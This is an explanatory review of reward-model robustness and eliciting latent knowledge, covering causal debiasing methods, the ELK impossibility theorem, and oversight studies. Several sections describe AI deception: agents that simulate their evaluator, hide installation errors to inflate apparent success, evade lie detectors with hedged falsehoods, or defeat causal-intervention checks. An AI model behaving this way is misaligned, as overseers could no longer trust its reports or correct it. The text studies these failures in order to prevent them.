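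Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the language model that makes the edits. Replacing that model with a weaker one cut Crome's lead on RewardBench from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method itself helps.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens a link that should matter, the one between an answer and the intention behind the prompt. It measures how well the two match by trying to predict the prompt from the answer, and uses this measure as an extra training signal. On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model by 3.6%.

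### Splitting the reward model's representation

CausalRM, the method of *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, requires no list of attributes of either kind. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a part for relevant features and a part for everything else. Training combines four pressures:

- The first part must predict people's choices, and the score may use only this part.
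- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- An additional network tries to predict people's choices from the second part, and training changes that part to make the network fail.

The theorem behind the method, mentioned in the previous section, shows that the learned representation is a reversible recoding of the relevant features under three main conditions. The misleading features must vary enough between environments, the representation must have the same distribution in every environment, and it must keep everything that helps to predict the reward. The second condition ensures that the representation depends only on the relevant features, because if it depended on a misleading one, some of the representation's values would be more common in one environment than in another. The theorem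 also assumes that the relevant features contain nothing superfluous, so the representation can't merge any of their values without losing information about the reward. The recoding must therefore be reversible.

The training procedure doesn't enforce these conditions. It doesn't record which environment an example came from or require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. The fourth pressure also removes from the second part anything that predicts people's choices, which in biased data includes length, so length could end up in the part that determines the score. The limit on information may exclude length if the relevant features predict choices well enough without it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

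The experiments are more encouraging than this gap suggests. In one, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They tested the reward models on dialogues with the phrase added to 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones. The standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data. CausalRM's was 70.6%, a loss of 1.7 points.

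In mathematics, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of the solution, but this compares different solutions, so it doesn't measure the causal effect of length. A stronger test replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases and the standard reward model's in 65%. Language models trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems on tests similar to the training data, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for the best rival.

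### Adding people's reasons

Hwang and colleagues assume that a person's stated reason for a preference identifies what caused it. They separate the part of a representation that lies along that reason from the remainder. A strict version of their method trains the remainder to contribute equally to the rewards of both options. A looser version only encourages the part along the reason to account for more of the difference in reward than the remainder does.

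In the main test, simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, until the researchers swapped the colours. After the swap, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons was 60% accurate at picking. Accuracy was 62% when the reasons were used as an extra training signal without splitting the representation, and 82% with the strict version. In a separate run, the strict version still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

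The looser version can do better when reasons vary between comparisons. In a pushing task where the background colour was misleading, it reached 79%, compared with 71% for the strict version and 37% without reasons.

Varied tasks account for some of the improvement. In a version with camera images and without any reasons, training on four tasks together instead of one raised accuracy at picking from 17% to 53%. Adding reasons raised it to 96%. A program generated all the reasons from the factors that determined the preferences, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people give vague or mistaken explanations.

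### Comparing the evidence

The gains look different when we compare each method with its strongest competitor in a particular test:

| Method | What designers must supply | Strongest competitor in the test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The misleading attribute | Standard reward model | 73 points fewer prompts with the phrase in every answer |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A language model to list causal attributes and edit answers | RRM | 5.3 points on RewardBench |
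| CausalRM | No attributes | Wang and colleagues' penalty | 3.5 points on dialogues with the added phrase |
| Hwang and colleagues | Reasons for some or all choices | Reasons as an extra training signal | 20 points at picking after the colour swap |

The methods can't be ranked by their improvements, because the tasks and measures differ. The largest improvements come from experiments in which the researchers added a strong misleading cue themselves. Only the third row compares two of these methods directly, and CausalRM's developers ran that comparison. They specified the phrase to ignore for the rival penalty but not for CausalRM, which still did better.

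Gains on ordinary tests are harder to interpret. In the numerical example, ignoring length slightly reduced accuracy under familiar conditions, yet CausalRM's accuracy on familiar mathematics problems rose from 67.9% to 70.1%. Something other than resistance to misleading cues, such as less overfitting to a limited dataset, may have contributed.

Benchmarks can contain misleading cues of their own. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text datasets for shortcuts, including RewardBench2, a newer benchmark. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal always indicated the correct choice. In the mathematics questions, a didactic opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. A reward model can score well on such questions by learning the shortcut.

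### Imperfect edits and unnamed correlates

Srivastava and colleagues accept that their edited answers only approximate counterfactuals. An edit that makes an answer less accurate may also make it less confident, and a reward model trained on the pair could learn to reward confidence. To counter this, they reuse the same pair as a tie under an unrelated question, where the more confident answer should earn no extra reward. They also tried creating ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while these rewrites worked best on the test of rewording.

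Correcting for attributes one by one leaves in place any that haven't been identified, and may even make them more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias shifts training pressure towards others. It cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit either length bias or sycophancy also became worse on the other.

Researchers have responded by automating the search for biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training against these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability. UNMASK likewise found known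 biases towards length and formatting without having them specified in advance. Such searches can't establish that no other biases remain. Fein and colleagues also find that some known biases persist after simple corrections to a reward model's internal representation.

No search can decide which correlations are misleading. Wang and colleagues' causal graph includes an arrow from length to people's choices, because labellers may favour long answers. Removing the effect of length then makes the reward model worse at predicting those choices, and whether this is an improvement depends on what the designers want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only evidence is the scores of an automated judge biased towards long answers. The developer cannot identify the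 effect of a design change on real usefulness from these scores, and collecting more of them only makes the biased estimate more precise.

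## Does correct feedback make an agent honest?

A reward model trained on biased labels learns the bias. One remedy is to use only labels that somebody has checked, but people can't check the answer to every question they want to ask an AI system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to report what it knows even about things people can't check.

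"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a video of the diamond in its place might result from tampering with the camera. The model must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays accurate in complicated ones.

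Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts the model's own picture of events into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief has put a convincing photograph in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

### Latent variables, truth and honesty

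*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, represents the problem as a causal influence diagram. Each question is about a variable Y, the agent's decision D is its answer, and the utility is the reward for that answer. A variable is latent for the agent or the developers if they don't observe it, and the problem concerns the variables that are latent for the developers.

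In the paper's main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature but not about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. A variable can also be latent for people who have all the agent's data. For example, a drone can use its raw laser measurements to work out how far away an object is, but its operators may receive the same measurements and be unable to do so.

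A training strategy has three parts: a utility that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data under the distributional shifts available for training, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The strategy solves the problem if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers every question honestly, including those about latent variables.

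An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the value y that maximises

P<sup>A</sup>(Y = y | pa)

where P<sup>A</sup> is the probability in the agent's own causal model and pa stands for its observations. An agent that considers sunshine 60% likely is honest if it answers "sunny", even if the day turns out to be cloudy. The definition covers best guesses only, not how confident the agent is.

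Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee to show how honesty and truthfulness can differ. An honest referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record will sometimes make a wrong offside call for lack of information. Another honest referee makes wrong calls because his model of the world is wrong. He falsely believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate reports.

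Without these two sources of error, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Suppose the agent's observations determine Y with certainty. The theorem that a capable agent must learn how its world works implies that the errors in the agent's causal model shrink as its regret falls. The correct value of Y has probability 1 in the true model. Once the error is less than a half, the agent therefore gives that value a probability above a half, so its best guess is always right.

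Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty when the agent lacks information, because its best strategy is to give the answer it considers most probable. For example, if an infallible video review scores every call a referee makes, he does best by following his linesman when he couldn't see the play himself. Economists use similar methods to get people to reveal what they know, such as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the winner of an auction always receives the object, whereas a deployed language model gets no reward for an honest answer. Training therefore has to give the model a goal that it will still pursue when nobody is scoring its answers.

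### Two goals with the same reward

A training environment is ambiguous between two utilities if they have the same optimal policies under every distributional shift used in training. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. The two utilities diverge substantially if, under some other shift, every policy that is optimal for one scores very poorly on the other.

Together, these conditions make goal misgeneralisation possible. An agent could pursue the wrong utility with complete competence everywhere and, because of the ambiguity, still behave optimally for the right utility in training. A training strategy that could produce any agent with optimal training behaviour could therefore produce this one, which would competently pursue the wrong goal under the other shift. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example.

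For questions about latent variables, the two utilities are "give the true answer" and "give the answer that the evaluator would mark correct". Friedl and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that predicts whether computer programs are correct and an engineer who marks its answers. The honest agent knows whether each program is correct, and the evaluation simulator knows whether the engineer thinks it is correct. The following numbers are invented.

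| 1,000 programs | Faulty programs the engineer passes | Honest agent's score | Simulator's score | Simulator's true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with predictable mistakes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Training without mistakes | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harder programs, after training | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

The theorem for the first row applies when the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, meaning that in some training condition the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because an agent that simulates the evaluator earns more reward than an honest one.

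Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. Suppose 400 of the programs are faulty and the engineer passes 50 of these at random. He still rejects each faulty program with 87.5% probability, so the agent maximizes its expected score by calling it faulty, and no agent can expect to score more than 950. But suppose 80 programs have timing errors and the engineer misses 50 of them. An agent that notices this will call all 80 correct and score 970, while the honest agent scores 950.

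The second and third rows illustrate the impossibility theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some under another shift. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof applies the argument for goal misgeneralisation to the truth and the evaluator's verdict. It requires a shift under which the evaluator often makes mistakes, because an agent that copied only very rare mistakes would hardly count as failing.

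Correcting the labels thus removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't give the honest agent one. Testing the agents on the harder programs wouldn't help either if the same engineer marked the answers, because the simulator would appear to be better.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it gives no probabilities, so training could still usually produce one. A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. An algorithm that always produced honest agents would therefore still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to expect this. Like the bounds on predicting an agent from its behaviour, the theorem allows for every possibility that fits the data.

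This premise already contains most of the conclusion. If training might produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training conditions, it might produce one that behaves badly elsewhere. The important practical question is whether developers can know more about their training than that.

The theorem on learnable mistakes and the one on when honesty and truthfulness coincide need stronger assumptions than the impossibility theorem. Both rely on the theorem about causal world models, so they assume, among other things, that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. The impossibility theorem requires only that a misgeneralising agent could exist.

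All the results assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world, and that the developers' questions refer to them unambiguously. But *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. A simple program can do this if a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country" and the model records what is at every point in space. If the model's concepts have no human counterpart, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. Assuming shared variables and unambiguous questions makes the developers' task easier, so the impossibility theorem would still apply without those assumptions.

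### Training where the evaluator would be wrong

To tell an honest agent from one that simulates the engineer who evaluates it, developers can include cases in which they know the truth and the engineer would get it wrong. If they plant faults that the engineer can't find in 100 of 1,000 cases and score the agent by the truth, the honest agent gets all 1,000 right and the simulator gets 900. However, an agent that predicts what the developers believe, including their knowledge of the planted faults, also gets 1,000. It will fail on faults that the developers would miss.

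*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of 197 proposals for solving the problem, warns that a system trained on a series of increasingly careful evaluators might learn to simulate an evaluator who is slightly better than any in the series but still overlooks some kinds of tampering. Developers could instead use simulated worlds in which they know every fact, but it is hard to make these realistic enough for honesty to carry over to the real world.

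*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar idea to train an honest persona, a second character that a language model adopts to report on its own answers. Another model writes the training examples. Its input includes two sets of instructions, one of which introduces a bias, and shows which set produced each answer. A reviewer who saw only the answers couldn't have written these examples, so the persona can't succeed by predicting what such a reviewer would say. It might still succeed by predicting what a reviewer who had seen the instructions would say.

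Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the evaluator to the model in every training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether a user had added two digits correctly. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and s for agreeing. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and a label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed.

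| Training | Accuracy | Rate of wrongly accepting the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Without labels | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| With shuffled labels | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| With correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

Correct labels helped a lot on average, but only six of the nine training runs learned to use them. The other three stayed sycophantic, even though the runs differed only in their random seed.

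The labels mattered because a model that can't identify s has no incentive to be honest. If all values of s are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer gets an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it. With the labels, the model can learn that honesty gets more reward when s is below 1, and it has to extend this to values below 0.5. This is easier than learning to be honest about latent variables, because the reward already favours the truth in half of the training conditions and anyone can check the sums.

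In the second experiment, which used more realistic text, Harris and colleagues trained a model on answers to political questions, written from four positions ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When they asked the trained model for unbiased answers, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time if the training examples had labels and 49.8% if they didn't. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented just under half of the decline caused by the biased data, though the original model also refused to answer more often. The model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, which may have affected the scores.

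The prize review had already covered this approach too. Labelling the data by evaluator stops a system from succeeding by simulating one fixed evaluator. But the system may instead learn what each kind of evaluator in the data would say, and then behave badly when the label describes a kind that wasn't in the data.

### Knowing what training favours

Developers could also avoid the theorem's conclusion if they knew that their algorithm had an inductive bias toward honesty, meaning that it tends to find honest agents among those that fit the data. Harris and colleagues review evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, which would help if reporting one's own beliefs is simpler than simulating someone else's. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes but copied others. Harris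 and colleagues expect systematic errors such as sycophancy to persist because a simple rule reproduces them.

Their arithmetic experiment suggests that the model's behavior before training also matters. Without labels, the reward barely distinguished honesty from agreement, and the model ended up about as sycophantic as it had been before training. Developers who rely on a model's existing tendencies in such cases need to know that it was honest to begin with.

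Many of the prize entries tried to create a suitable bias by penalising some property of human simulators. One idea was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until the camera no longer catches the movement. A human simulator reports the theft every time until that last attempt, when it suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the last attempt as for the one before. But the penalty works only if similar events have similar representations inside the model. If the model stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the representation only slightly but changes the meaning a lot.

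Another idea was to test the reporter with causal interventions. The developers make the smallest change to the model's internal state that alters one answer, for example from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone". They recompute everything downstream and check whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. An honest reporter should pass, because its answers depend on the model's own picture of events. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter simulates a human but also checks one part of the computation for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats them as a coded description of the imaginary situation and simulates a human who has been told about it. Inserting that description is a smaller change than really changing the model's beliefs, so the test would select it, and all the answers would be consistent.

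These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. They describe how a reporter could defeat each method, but do not show that training would produce such a reporter. Like the impossibility theorem, they rule out a guarantee, but they do not establish how well the methods would work in practice.

### Feedback on what happens inside the model

The theorem doesn't cover training that uses an agent's internal representations as well as its answers. Harris and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which a language model's internal activity helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. Developers could use such signals to build a lie detector and reward the model for answers that pass it.

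*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Some models learned to word false answers evasively or mix them with partial truths, which made the detector much less likely to flag them. The paper concludes that the method is safest when the detector is very accurate and training keeps the model close to an honest reference model. The detector worked well on casual language, foreign languages and verse, so passing tests on unfamiliar text did not make it safe to train against.

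A detector can also have the ambiguity it was meant to remove. Its developers have to train it on statements whose truth they know, and for those statements "the model believes this" and "a person would believe this" may coincide, so the detector could learn to recognise either. To distinguish them, the developers again need cases in which the model has information that people lack, and some way to establish what that information is.

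### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators often make predictable mistakes because they don't see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the user sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

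Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix, and skipping the installation 0. When the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that there was a hidden failure, so a silent log appears to be worth −3.

| Action | True average value | Average value as it appears to the user |
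|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Training on this user's feedback favours hiding errors, and would stop doing so only if the user thought that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure. A user who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would correctly value a silent log at −6.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better than it would under the best policy and the user overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the user will underestimate it less. For example, it might print a long log that nobody wants to read because a sceptical user would otherwise assume it had done nothing. A doctoral student does the same by spending an entire weekly meeting proving that they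 worked last week, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, when compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation. Unlike the causal definition of deception, the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to what the agent believes or intends.

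If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can take this into account. An evaluator who sees the observations o judges them to be worth

Σ<sub>s</sub> B(s | o) G(s)

where s is a sequence of events that might have happened, B(s | o) is the evaluator's probability for it, and G(s) is its value. The evaluator's choices reveal these sums up to a constant. They don't reveal any change to G that leaves every sum the same. In the installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed errors, so the user's choices show only an average value for the two. A value function that greatly overrates success with suppressed errors would also fit.

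In four small tests, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that used the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training with the belief model found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the ambiguity was also present there.

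*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, because nobody could write down a real person's probability for every possible sequence of events. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers knew this, they could treat the praise as evidence that people value grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for its position. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can really occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent what evaluators believe, but haven't tested this.

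Predicting the evaluator's beliefs helps to recover the evaluator's values. The developers must still apply those values to what actually happened, so they need an accurate account of events. If only the AI system can supply one, they again face the problem of getting it to report honestly.

### When most evaluators are biased

Using more evaluators corrects mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most evaluators share. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, model each evaluator's feedback as the sum of the true reward, a systematic bias, and noise. If the biases make the wrong action look best on average, an agent that learns from the average will choose that action almost all the time, and its total loss will grow in proportion to the length of training. Ghasemi and Crowley call this lasting separation between the learned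 and true objectives "objective decoupling."

Their remedy is to audit the evaluators. Now and then the agent can check a reward against a fixed rule, or axiom, such as a safety constraint. It then multiplies its trust in each evaluator by

exp(−η × |feedback − axiom|)

where η sets how fast trust changes, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In one test, an agent moves around a grid where the true reward is −50 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for candy. 80% of the evaluators are sycophantic and report −1 for lava and 10 for candy. With η = 0.1, a single audit at the lava multiplies the trust placed in them, relative to the truthful evaluators, by exp(−4.9), or about 0.007. This reduces their share of the total trust from 80% to about 3%. The agent's estimate of the reward for candy drops from 8.0 to 0.2, and a second audit makes it negative.

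Auditing also worked with 80% of evaluators biased in two other settings, including a simulated hopping robot whose biased evaluators penalised movement. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree, works best when few are biased but fails once most are. Auditing still works as long as some evaluators are truthful, but if all are biased, there is no true signal to recover.

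Even if this succeeded completely, the agent would only get correct feedback in training, where the impossibility theorem still applies. The proof also requires every biased evaluator to deviate further from the axioms than any truthful one. In the grid, the sycophants lied about both lava and candy, and the axiom covered lava. Sycophants who lied only about candy would pass every audit and keep their 80%.
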